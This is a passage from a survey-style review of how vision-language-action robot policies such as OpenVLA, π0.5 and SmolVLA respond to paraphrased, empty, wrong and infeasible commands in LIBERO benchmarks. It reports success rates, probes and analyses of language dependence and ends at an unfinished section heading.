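In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that LIBERO-Plus appends settings to the commands in 8,493 of its 10,030 test variants. A policy may therefore read "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" after the actual request. The variants with rewritten commands don't contain this text, so it doesn't affect the 25.3-point drop. Removing the settings from the affected variants raised the success rates of two versions of the compact policy SmolVLA by 17.7 to 51.7 points, depending on the suite, but changed those of the other eight policies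 by at most 8.2 points.

### The wrong-instruction probe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, objected that blank text confuses two explanations. A policy may complete its task because it always ignores language, or because it falls back on a habit when the text is unusable. They therefore used commands that the policy knew well but that belonged to another task. The probe has four steps:

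1. Put the robot in a starting state of one task, give it the correct instruction and record whether it succeeds.
2. Return to the same starting state and give it the instruction of the task five places further on in the suite's list of ten.
3. Check again for the original task, whatever the robot has been told to do.
4. Repeat this for all ten tasks and compare the two success rates.

If the robot puts the bowl on the plate after a command to turn on the stove, it evidently didn't need the instruction to put the bowl on the plate. The language share is the fraction of successes that disappear under the wrong instruction:

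language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

OpenVLA-OFT completed 242 of 250 episodes on the Spatial suite with the correct instruction and 186 with the wrong one. Its language share, the fraction of successes lost when the instruction was wrong, was 23% (56 of 242).

Li and colleagues describe the share as an upper bound on how much of the success requires the instruction. A policy might be able to complete the original task with no instruction, but abandon it when given the wrong one. The share includes such episodes even though they didn't require the instruction.

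They applied the probe to three policies trained by imitation. Each entry lists success with the correct instruction, success with the wrong one, and the language share in brackets.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% → 74.4% (23%) | 85.6% → 2.4% (97%) | 98.8% → 72.4% (27%) |
| Object | 98.0% → 96.4% (2%) | 87.6% → 1.2% (99%) | 98.0% → 32.0% (67%) |
| Goal | 100.0% → 0.0% (100%) | 76.0% → 0.0% (100%) | 97.2% → 0.0% (100%) |
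| Long | 95.0% → 87.0% (8%) | 55.0% → 0.0% (100%) | 95.0% → 58.0% (39%) |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never needs its instruction on LIBERO's Object suite but always needs it on the Goal suite. The claim that VLAs ignore language is therefore true of this policy on Object but not on Goal. Averaging over LIBERO's four suites hides this difference.

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have the same seven-billion-parameter backbone and learned from the same demonstrations, so the shortcut was equally available to both. OpenVLA-OFT used it wherever the scenes allowed, whereas OpenVLA depended on its instruction on every suite. The low entropy H(l | s) therefore made the shortcut possible but didn't guarantee that a policy would use it. Li and colleagues can't tell which design choice matters, because OpenVLA-OFT also has a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position. OpenVLA-OFT depends less on its instruction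 but has a higher standard LIBERO score on all four suites.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the robot could have carried out the wrong instructions. On Spatial and Goal, it always could. On Object, four of the ten instructions named an item that wasn't in the scene, but OpenVLA-OFT's language share was just as low on the other six, at 1%. On Long, it never could, so the 87.0% there means that OpenVLA-OFT usually carried out the scene's familiar task when told to do something impossible. A policy that correctly declined would have scored zero and had a language share of 100%.

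These results also cast doubt on Fei and colleagues' explanation that performance on Long dropped in their blank-text test because long tasks need more guidance. Lian and colleagues' vision-only model reached 86.0% on Long, and OpenVLA-OFT nearly matched its normal score there when given an instruction for another task. The scene evidently contains enough information, so the blank text itself may have disrupted the policy. Fei and colleagues also reported no significant drop on Goal, which is puzzling because a policy can't identify the task from the scene there.

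A language share of 100% still leaves open what the robot did instead.

### Five instructions in one scene

Ide and colleagues filled this gap in the Goal suite by checking for both the original task and the one named in the instruction. They ran eight VLAs through 500 episodes under each of five instructions: the task's own instruction, the same instruction with two filler adverbs added (such as "instead" and "presumably"), the same with eight added, the instruction for the next task in the list, and an empty string. SmolVLA-LP is a version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data.

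| Policy | Own instruction | Two filler words | Eight filler words | Another task's instruction: named task done | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 68.8% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 36.0% | 1.8% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 5.8% |
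| Evo-1 | 89.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 9.2% |

In this scene, the policies almost always follow their instructions. When given another task's instruction, no policy completed the original task, and each completed the named task about as often as it normally completes its tasks. Most of the remaining failures are therefore probably ordinary failures of motor skill.

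This test is fairly easy to pass, however, because all ten tasks share a scene and the policy learned the other task's instruction in that same scene. The table-lookup robot, which matches its command against ten stored strings, would pass too. The result shows that these policies don't ignore language, but it doesn't show that they understand commands outside training.

A different weakness is sensitivity to filler words. SmolVLA completes the named task in 82.8% of episodes when the instruction changes to another task's, but adding two uninformative adverbs cuts its success on its own task from 77.6% to 16.0%. The effect depends little on which words are added. In the Object suite, Ide and colleagues also appended random pairs from a list of 200 ordinary words, such as "penguin" and "midnight". SmolVLA's success fell by 36.3 points on average and SmolVLA-LP's by 69.1, while the other six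 policies changed by at most 4.5.

A drop in success after a change of text is therefore weak evidence that the policy lost information it needed. Adding "Instead presumably" removes nothing from the command, but SmolVLA still fails. On Goal, every policy's success rate falls below 10% with an empty string, as expected when nothing identifies the task, but the unfamiliar input may also cause some of the drop. A separate test is needed to determine which task a policy performs without a command.

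### Whether reinforcement learning removes the shortcut

Almost all the policies above learned by imitation, but a policy trained with RL can use the vision shortcut just as easily. RL would discourage the shortcut only if the same scene came with different commands, so that a policy that ignored the command would sometimes miss the reward.

There is little direct evidence. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, including RIPT-VLA, which starts from OpenVLA-OFT and continues training with RL, using a reward for success. Rewritten commands lowered RIPT-VLA's success by 17.4 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 15.6. RL made little difference to the result, but a rewording test can't show whether either policy used its command.

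The two-object tests by Liu, Gao and colleagues are more informative. Their PPO policy mostly chose the named object, although its training scenes had never required it to use the command. The policy was built on OpenVLA, which also depended heavily on its instruction in Li and colleagues' probe. PPO evidently didn't remove that dependence, even though using the instruction earned no extra reward during training. With familiar objects, the version trained by imitation chose about as well, so any benefit from PPO was limited to new objects.

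### What each change to the command can reveal

The table shows how to interpret each probe. Success means completing the original task in the first three probes and the new task when the target is changed.

| Command given | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blank text | The policy can do without a command in this scene | Whether it lacked information or the unfamiliar input disrupted it |
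| Nonsense | The policy can do without a meaningful command in this scene | The same, and whether another string would have had the same effect |
| Another task's instruction | The policy can do the task even when told to do something else | Whether it did the named task, unless the test checks for that too |
| Changed target | The policy used the new command and had the skill to carry it out | Whether it ignored the command, misinterpreted it or lacked the skill |

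The third probe shows most clearly whether a policy uses its instruction, provided that the scene allows both tasks and the test checks for both. Only the changed target tests for something that a lookup table of training instructions couldn't supply, but interpreting its failures requires examining what the robot did. Chen, Hou and colleagues examined the robot's behaviour in 120 altered episodes of the Goal suite. π0.5 met or nearly met the new requirement in 15 of them, stayed with the original task in 55, and carried out a different training task in another 44. Those 44 would count as failures in a success rate, just like the 55, even though the policy had changed its behaviour in response to the new command.

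## How policies respond to paraphrases

To follow a paraphrase, the policy only has to recognise which of its tasks the user means; it needs no new motor skill. Early experiments raised hopes that a pretrained text encoder would make this recognition possible without further training on language.

### Early tests with pretrained encoders

Hill and colleagues trained their agents by RL on template commands and tested them on commands that people had typed. In one task, the room held two objects, and the agent had to lift the one named in a command such as "find a pillow". In the other, it had to put one of three objects on either a bed or a tray. For the second task, the researchers collected commands by showing people a red object and a white bed or tray and having them ask, without mentioning colour, for the object to be put on the bed or tray. These commands contained 180 different words,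 compared with 19 in the templates, and some had typos or named the wrong object.

| Text encoder | Find: templates | Find: synonyms | Put: templates | Put: both nouns replaced | Put: human commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors learned from reward | 91% | 58% | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Pretrained vectors for single word pieces | 89% | 62% | 99% | 36% | 55% |
| BERT, averaged over the command | 93% | 77% | 99% | 57% | 49% |
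| BERT with a trained attention layer and typos in training | 89% | 74% | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The scores for finding objects overstate how many synonyms the agents recognise, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction q of the synonyms and guesses on the rest. With BERT, 0.93q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.77, so q is about 63%. For the agent that learned its word vectors from reward, q is only about 20%.

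An unknown word can also make an agent perform worse than guessing. When only the word for the bed or tray changed, the agent with learned word vectors still had a familiar name for the object and two places to choose between. Guessing the place should have given a success rate of about 50%, but the agent succeeded in 9% of episodes.

Pretrained vectors for single word pieces helped with one-word swaps, such as "vehicle" for "car", but helped much less when several words changed at once. BERT's context-dependent vectors had their largest advantage when both nouns were new. Adding typos during training, by replacing each letter with a neighbouring key 1% of the time, raised success on human commands from 43% to 70% for the agent with the attention layer. People new to the game scored 69% on a similar test because some commands were ambiguous or wrong.

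Lynch and Sermanet (2021), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, found a similar benefit from a pretrained sentence encoder in a policy trained by imitation. Their simulated robot arm worked with a drawer, a sliding door, buttons and a block. On about 15,000 instructions with unseen synonyms, the policy succeeded 60.2% of the time with the encoder and 37.6% without it. On instructions translated into 16 languages, it succeeded 56.0% of the time with the encoder and 27.9% without it.

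The 27.9% is surprisingly high for a policy whose training commands shared no vocabulary with these languages, since a random policy scored zero. The policy is very unlikely to have understood the translations, so part of its 37.6% on English synonyms probably also came from tasks it tended to do regardless of the instruction. Lynch and Sermanet stress that their test covers new ways of asking for the same behaviours, not new kinds of task.

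*Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) extends the approach to teams of real robots. A language model turns a command such as "navigate to the top edge" into a vector, and a separate policy learns by offline RL to act on that vector. The researchers recorded a single robot moving at random and combined the recordings to simulate a team for training. According to the project page, *Commanding multi-robot systems with natural language*, the robots still accomplished their tasks "in most cases" when commands contained phrases absent from training, such as "go to the" and "north east". The page provides videos but no success rates, so this transfer appears possible, but its reliability is unknown. The commands were also simple, since each only needed to specify a destination.

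### Why similar vectors help, and where they fail

Let e(l) be the vector for command l, and let g(s, e(l)) be the action that the policy computes from it. If g never changes by more than L for each unit of distance between vectors, then a paraphrase l′ satisfies

‖g(s, e(l′)) − g(s, e(l))‖ ≤ L ‖e(l′) − e(l)‖

Pretraining on text can make the distance on the right small, but L depends on the layers the policy learns from its training commands. Those layers have to produce different actions for different tasks, so if training commands for two tasks have similar vectors, the action must change quickly somewhere between them. A paraphrase whose vector falls in that region may produce the wrong action even though it is close to the original command's vector.

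The ten commands in LIBERO's Spatial suite differ only in where they say the bowl is, so matching a paraphrase to the nearest command can pick the wrong one. Li and colleagues took paraphrases of LIBERO's commands and used a sentence encoder to find the nearest of the suite's ten training instructions. For paraphrases with a new sentence structure, the nearest instruction belonged to the right task in only 62.9% of cases on Spatial, compared with 100% on Object. Matching by three-letter sequences raised the Spatial figure to 75.7%. Replacing a user's command with the nearest training instruction would therefore sometimes send the robot to the wrong bowl, and it would prevent the robot from following commands with new goals.

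### New wording compared with new goals

Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues (2025), in *CrafText Benchmark*, tested RL agents on much more varied language. Their agents play Craftax, a game of gathering materials, making tools and building, in which the world changes while the agent acts. GPT-4 wrote five or six wordings for each goal, and a program checked whether the agent had reached it. One test set rewords the training goals, and the other combines familiar objects in new ways, such as a square of stone when training included squares of plants.

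Three of the four agents learned with PPO. PPO-T receives a sentence vector from a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. PPO-T+ receives a plan that GPT-4 wrote from the instruction. FiLM uses the text to rescale the features in its vision network. The fourth agent, Dynalang, learns to predict future images and text.

| Agent | Training instructions | Paraphrases | New object combinations |
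|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| PPO-T+ | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| FiLM | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Dynalang | 15% | 5% | 10% |

The three PPO agents lost 4 to 10 points on paraphrases and 17 or 18 on new combinations. The drop on new combinations may have been larger partly because those goals were harder to carry out. The agents also had an advantage on paraphrases because each training goal came with several wordings. Dynalang's results are weak evidence about language because it rarely succeeded.

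Paraphrasing affected some kinds of task much more than others. FiLM's success rate at building fell from 38% to 20% under new wording, but its success rate at placing objects in a given position stayed at about 30%. Some of the losses may come from faulty paraphrases. One paraphrase in the appendix replaces "to the left of a furnace" with "one block north of it", which changes the task.

PPO-T+ had the best result on new combinations but lost 10 points on paraphrases, more than the simpler PPO-T did. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may write a different plan when the wording of an instruction changes. If so, having a capable language model write the plans does not solve the problem, because the policy still has to follow a plan unlike those it trained on.

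### New names for familiar objects

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, measured which changes of wording do the most damage to VLAs. They used the ten commands of LIBERO's Goal suite and left everything except the wording unchanged. Their benchmark varies two parts of a command independently:

- **The object.** A paraphrase can add a detail ("gas stove") or use one of two kinds of synonym ("cooktop" or "cooker").
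- **The action.** There are ten variations, from another verb ("switch on the stove") to a polite request ("could you turn on the stove?") or a hint ("the stove is still off").

The 4,092 paraphrases cover 43 types, made up of three object variations, ten action variations and their thirty combinations. Most types have about 100 paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and checked them. Fifteen people then judged a sample of 205, and a majority accepted all but one as asking for the same behaviour.

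All seven policy configurations learned by imitation. The table compares their success on the original commands and on all paraphrases, then splits the paraphrases by whether the objects kept their original names.

| Policy | Original commands | All paraphrases | Same object names | Object synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 56.0% |
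| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 66.2% | 29.1% |
| π0.5, only the action generator fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 30.2% |

The overall drops range from 22.8 to 51.9 points, and synonyms for objects cause most of the decline. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 90% of episodes when a paraphrase keeps the object's original name, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changes, but in only about 40% when the object has a new name. Kim and colleagues point out that LIBERO always uses the same name for each object, so training never rewards a policy for treating "stove" and "cooktop" alike. A tabletop robot also has few possible actions, and the object often determines which one makes sense. A policy that has identified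 the stove can guess that the task is to turn it on, unless another command also involves the stove.

In the version of π0.5 in the table's last row, the vision-and-language model stayed frozen, so fine-tuning could not damage what it had learned about synonyms. The policy still kept only half of its success under paraphrase, while the fully fine-tuned version kept 73%. Protecting a pretrained encoder evidently isn't enough if the action generator can't use its output well. Hill and colleagues' best agent also fell from 98% to 70% when both nouns changed, so their results were closer to these than their optimism about human wording suggests.

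Indirect requests reduced success further. Average success across the seven configurations fell from 82.7% with the action wording unchanged to about 48% for questions and hints. These results are harder to interpret as failures of understanding. "Is the stove heating up?" may be a request to turn the stove on, but a robot could also sensibly answer the question or ask what the user wants. The human judges disagreed most about these indirect requests.

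### Wrong task or poor execution

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the robot had misunderstood the paraphrase or had only carried out the task badly. They compared the path of the robot's hand with its usual path in successful attempts.

For each task, they averaged the successful paths to get a reference path. They then measured each path's distance from the reference with dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths before comparing them so that differences in speed don't count. If a failed path was no farther from the reference than the farthest successful path, they classified the failure as poor execution. Otherwise, they classified it as a failure to identify the task.

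By this measure, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures came from not identifying the task. The lowest figure was for the version of π0.5 with the frozen vision-and-language model, which often failed even on the original commands. The cut-off was lenient about what counted as identifying the task, and with stricter cut-offs, even more failures were attributed to not identifying it.

The method provides good evidence that paraphrases rarely just make the robot clumsy, but weaker evidence that the robot chose a different task, because a hand that wandered aimlessly or hardly moved would also be far from the reference path.

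### The cost of a paraphrase by policy and wording

Li and colleagues measured how paraphrasing instructions affected the success of three policies trained by imitation on all four LIBERO suites. They gave the policy one paraphrase for a whole episode and compared the result with that of the training instruction from the same starting state. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

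| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | −38.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Object | −15.6 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Goal | −36.8 | −10.4 | −7.2 |
| Long | −19.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the drop in performance from paraphrasing is clearly different from zero only on Goal. The small drops on the other three suites don't all mean that the policy understood the new wording, since OpenVLA-OFT has a low language share there. π0.5's result on Object is better evidence of robustness, because its language share is high and the new wording didn't lower its performance.

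All three policies depend entirely on the instruction in the Goal suite, so their drops in success rate are directly comparable. Paraphrasing the instruction caused a relative drop of 48% for OpenVLA, but only 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. The two stronger policies therefore followed most paraphrases even on this suite.

The type of rewording mattered greatly for OpenVLA. On the Spatial suite, replacing words while keeping the sentence structure lowered its score by 14.8 points, and typos and irregular capitals lowered it by 28.8. Structural rewrites, such as a sentence that ends "and its new spot is on the plate", lowered it by 48.0. The model had fitted narrowly to the wording of its training instructions. On the demonstrations, its average loss per action token was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase, which correspond to typical probabilities of 99.98%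 and about 7% for the demonstrated token.

OpenVLA's success also fell less when a paraphrase was more similar to the training instruction, as measured by their sentence vectors. The rank correlation between this similarity and success relative to the training instruction was 0.47 for OpenVLA, 0.21 for OpenVLA-OFT, and close to zero for π0.5.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the task. One of the researchers, who could not see which suite or type each pair came from, rejected 78 of the 240 paraphrases, although a language model had approved them all. Excluding the rejected paraphrases changed the estimated performance drops little. On Goal, the rejected paraphrases lowered performance more than the accepted ones did, by 55.8 points compared with 31.8 for OpenVLA. Part of that difference may result from correct behaviour, since a robot that follows a changed request will fail a test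 that checks for the original task.

### Why the two sets of results differ

OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 in Li and colleagues' test, even though both used the Goal suite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to object names, which their generator always preserved and LIBERO-Para's often did not.

Kim and colleagues' figures support this explanation. About 52% of LIBERO-Para's paraphrases replace an object's name with a synonym. On the rest, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 90.0% of the time, 7.9 points below its score on the original commands. π0.5 dropped 9.1 points, compared with 7.2 in Li and colleagues' test, so the two studies agree closely about new sentences with familiar nouns. A policy's overall score on paraphrases depends heavily on how many nouns the test replaces.

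### Why combining several paraphrases fails

Language models often give better answers when they produce several and take a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Li and colleagues tried an equivalent for robots. At each decision, the policy proposed one action for the training instruction and one for each of three paraphrases. The robot then carried out the medoid, the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others. The researchers chose the medoid over the average because averaging two good grasps from opposite sides could drive the hand into the object.

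The average is easier to analyse, however. Write the action proposed under wording k as

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + bₖ + εₖ

Here a* is a correct action, bₖ is the systematic error, or bias, that this wording causes, and εₖ is random error with a mean of zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average over K wordings is

E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σₖ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σₖ E‖εₖ‖²

Averaging the proposals from K paraphrases reduces random error as K grows, but it reduces bias only if the paraphrases' biases point in different directions and cancel. Suppose every paraphrase moves the hand, on average, 2 cm too far to the left, with an independent random error whose variance is 1 cm². One proposal has an expected squared error of 4 + 1 = 5 cm². Averaging four reduces it to 4.25 cm², but adding more paraphrases cannot bring it below 4 cm².

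Self-consistency samples all its answers from one prompt, so they share the same bias, and combining them reduces random error. Combining answers across paraphrases can increase the error if one of the wordings is the training instruction, because its small bias is mixed with the larger biases of the others.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, with 250 episodes for each method.

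| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction alone | 85.6% |
| Medoid of four samples from the training instruction | 86.4% |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| The paraphrase with the most confident action | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |

Taking the medoid of four proposals didn't lower the score when all four came from the training instruction, so the method of combining them wasn't the problem. With a single paraphrase, combining four samples scored 10.4 points higher than using the most likely action, so some of the error was random, but the result was still 27.6 points below the training instruction. Combining three different paraphrases gained only 5.6 points over using one, too little to distinguish from chance, so their biases evidently didn't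 cancel.

When the training instruction was among the four wordings, medoid selection chose that instruction's action only 28% of the time, little more than the 25% expected from random selection. Choosing the most confident proposal selected that action 37% of the time, but performance still fell by 13 points. OpenVLA's confidence is therefore a weak indicator of whether a command resembles the one it was trained on.

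For OpenVLA-OFT, combining the training instruction with paraphrases made no clear difference on Spatial and lowered success by 4.0 points on Goal. Processing four wordings took about three times as long as processing one. After Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on paraphrases, using the medoid no longer reduced its success, but did not measurably improve it either.

These experiments used policies trained by imitation, but the formula applies regardless of training method. An RL policy trained with only one wording per task can have the same kind of bias, and sampling more actions from it would not remove that bias either.

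## How policies respond to empty, irrelevant and infeasible commands

Unlike a paraphrase, an empty, irrelevant or infeasible command doesn't specify a task that the policy can do, so the robot should stay still or ask what the user wants. A success rate doesn't measure whether the robot did so.

Jang and colleagues gave empty, irrelevant and infeasible commands to policies in LIBERO's Goal kitchen and recorded whether the robot moved, what it touched and which tasks it completed.

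### A test that changes only the text

They took 20 starting states from each of the ten tasks and ran the policy once from each of these 200 states for every command. The positions of the cabinet, stove and wine rack stayed the same, as did the random seeds for the policy's noise. Any difference between two runs from the same state therefore comes from the text.

An episode could last 300 steps. After each step, the simulator checked the goals of all ten tasks, so it also registered tasks that nobody had requested. Each episode fell into one of four categories:

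| Outcome | Completed a task | Touched an object or fixture | Hand moved 5 cm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Attempt | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Non-contact motion | No | No | Yes |
| Non-start | No | No | No |

The 5 cm limit leaves a wide margin, because an arm that the controller holds still drifts by a few millimetres at most, whereas reaching an object takes tens of centimetres.

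The commands included an empty string, "do something" and "xxx". They also included six irrelevant sentences, such as "the coffee is hot", six requests involving absent objects, such as "turn on the television", and six impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Jang and colleagues count a response to any of these commands as correct only if the policy does not start acting.

Jang and colleagues tested six checkpoints, or saved versions of trained policies, all trained by imitation and tuned on LIBERO. Two are versions of GR00T N1.7, one released by its developer, NVIDIA, and one that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. Another, Fast-WAM, is the only one that also learns to predict future video.

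### Every policy moved in every episode

None of the six checkpoints had a non-start when given the empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The table shows how often each checkpoint completed its own task with the normal instruction, and how often it completed any of the ten tasks with the other three.

| Checkpoint | Own instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
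| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Given an empty command, five of the six policies still completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. π0.5 completed a task almost as often without a command as with one.

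The standard success rate almost entirely hides this behavior. Under the empty string, π0.5 completed the task that the starting state came from in only 9.0% of episodes. This score is low because the kitchen has many tasks, not because the robot usually did nothing. The 200 states are divided equally among ten tasks, so if a policy completes some task 94% of the time, and which task it completes doesn't depend on where the state came from, it will match the expected task about 9.4% of the time.

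Each policy favoured one or two tasks. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of its 200 episodes without a command, and NVIDIA's version of GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The version that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned usually put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove. Since all the policies started from the same states, the scene alone can't explain why they favoured different tasks.

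Despite these preferences, a policy's response to a given state can vary. When Jang and colleagues repeated the empty-command test on GR00T with new random seeds, the same starting state led to the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases. The wording of a meaningless command also has some effect. Evo-1 usually put the bowl on the plate, but under "do something" it put the bowl on the stove in 42 episodes and on the plate in 41.

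### The command selects the task but not whether to act

When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints another task's instruction, the checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, about as often as they completed their own task. From the same states with an empty command, they completed that other task in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes. The command therefore strongly influenced which task the robot did.

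It had no such influence on whether the robot started. When told to perform the six impossible actions, each checkpoint moved in all 200 of its episodes, and they completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0%. Requests involving absent objects, such as opening a missing refrigerator, were tested on the fine-tuned version, which completed an unrelated task in 63.5% of episodes, almost exactly the rate for an empty command.

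The probability that the robot starts and then pursues task k under command l has two factors:

P(start, k | l) = P(start | l) P(k | start, l)

A policy that recognised infeasible commands would rarely start acting on them, so its first factor would be low. In these tests, the robot started every time, so the command could affect only the second factor.

Jang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version of GR00T completed some task in 96.5% of episodes with its normal instruction but in only 43.5% with an empty one. In all the other episodes with an empty instruction, it touched something but finished nothing. The instruction evidently affects how often the robot completes a task, even if it doesn't affect whether it starts moving. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the scene, rather than the instruction, determines whether the robot executes a task at all.

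The result for infeasible commands also comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture. Each sentence was used in only about 33 episodes per checkpoint. One of the six supposedly impossible actions, "wash the plate in the sink", also names an object that isn't there.

### SmolVLA moves without completing a task

When given an empty command, SmolVLA completed a task in only five of 200 episodes, but in 198 of them the first thing its gripper touched was the stove. Someone who counted only completed tasks might wrongly conclude that the policy refrains from acting when it has no instruction.

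When told to "do something", SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 episodes, but the robot's hand moved at least 5 cm in every one of them. The median of its largest displacement per episode was 42 cm. The differences between completing no task, touching nothing and staying still matter to a person standing next to the robot.

SmolVLA also has the lowest success rate on normal instructions, so Jang and colleagues can't tell whether it selected no task or selected one and failed. Poor motor skill alone seems an unlikely explanation, since it completes three quarters of its own tasks. Unfamiliar text may also disrupt its movements, as it did when Ide and colleagues added two filler words to a valid instruction.

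### Beyond one simulated kitchen

Jang and colleagues used a single kitchen layout and did not test on a real robot. The layout matters because all ten tasks are always possible in it, whereas many other LIBERO scenes suggest only one task.

Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 with gibberish and empty strings on three LIBERO suites. In the Goal suite, both policies fell back on a default task, so they completed the intended task in only 7% to 13% of episodes. In the Object suite, where the groceries on the table can identify the target, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and π0.5 in 62% to 72%. These results extend Zhou and colleagues' demonstration with nonsense instructions, which covered a single task.

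Jang and colleagues suggest that completing a task without an instruction would be the intended behaviour in scenes like these. That is true if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrations, but a basket being next to some groceries doesn't mean anyone has asked for them to be packed.

A policy can still follow a damaged command if enough words remain. In the Goal suite, Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 74% of episodes when they kept only the content words, and in 67% when they dropped words. A rule that stopped the robot whenever the text looked damaged would therefore block many commands the robot could follow.

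The same pattern appears with a different robot and different scenes. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 by imitation to pick up objects with a simulated two-armed robot, then varied the command in 100 fixed scenes of six objects each. The robot reached the object named in the original command in 74% of scenes. When the command named another visible object instead, the robot reached that one in 72%. When the command named an absent object, the robot still reached for something in 99% of scenes and lifted something in 66%. With an empty command, it reached for something in 100% of scenes and lifted something in 64%.

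Those lift rates are higher than the 48% for the original command, but this doesn't mean the robot worked better without a valid target. Lifting any of six objects is easier than lifting a particular one, and episodes without a valid target always ran for the full time limit.

Infeasible commands cause similar trouble in driving. The system in *Cartender* (2026) carried out 53.4% of infeasible instructions when its check on whether an instruction fits the scene was disabled. The 5 cm criterion for a robot arm wouldn't transfer to driving, because a moving car can't respond to an impossible request by keeping its controls still. It has to continue driving safely without carrying out the request.

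### When failure looks like refusal

A robot that doesn't complete an infeasible command may have declined it or tried and failed. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines this difference using 1,413 altered versions of the commands for LIBERO's 40 tasks. Some contain contradictory requirements, while others name an absent object, describe a false spatial relation or require something physically impossible.

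They tested eight VLAs, all trained by imitation, from five starting states per command. They paired each run with one from the same state in which the command was valid, and checked both runs for the original task. With valid commands, the policies completed it in 78.7% to 99.0% of runs. With the altered commands, they still completed it in 22.5% to 77.2%. Averaged over the eight policies, the rates for the four types of conflict were:

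| Conflict | Original task completed anyway |
|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 69.9% |
| Absent or invalid object | 64.3% |
| False spatial relation | 51.0% |
| Physically impossible request | 46.6% |

If there is only one bowl and the user describes its position wrongly, moving it may still be what the user wants, although asking first would be safer. Completing the original task is harder to defend when the user has asked for something else that is impossible.

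OpenVLA had the lowest completion rate under altered commands, 22.5%, which fits its strong dependence on the instruction in Li and colleagues' probe. To find out whether its failures were refusals, Hou and colleagues looked only at pairs in which the policy succeeded with the valid command and failed with the altered one. They compared how large the arm's movements were on average in the two runs:

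suppression = 1 − average movement with altered command / average movement with valid command

If the arm stopped at once, suppression would be close to 100%. It averaged 37.0% for OpenVLA, the highest of the eight policies, and between 13.3% and 32.0% for the others. The robot's hand also covered, on average, 59% to 74% of its usual approach towards the original target. Hou and colleagues use the term Failed Persistence for this pattern, in which the robot keeps pursuing the original task but doesn't complete it.

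They also found that the hand's path over the first 20 actions resembled its path in the valid run. This is weaker evidence, because both runs start from the same position and a hand heading for another object may not have moved far from the usual path by then. The limited suppression is stronger evidence, because an arm that keeps moving with most of its usual intensity has not stopped in response to the command. Individual failures varied widely, however, so the averages don't show that every failed run was an attempt at the original task.

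### How training data lead to movement

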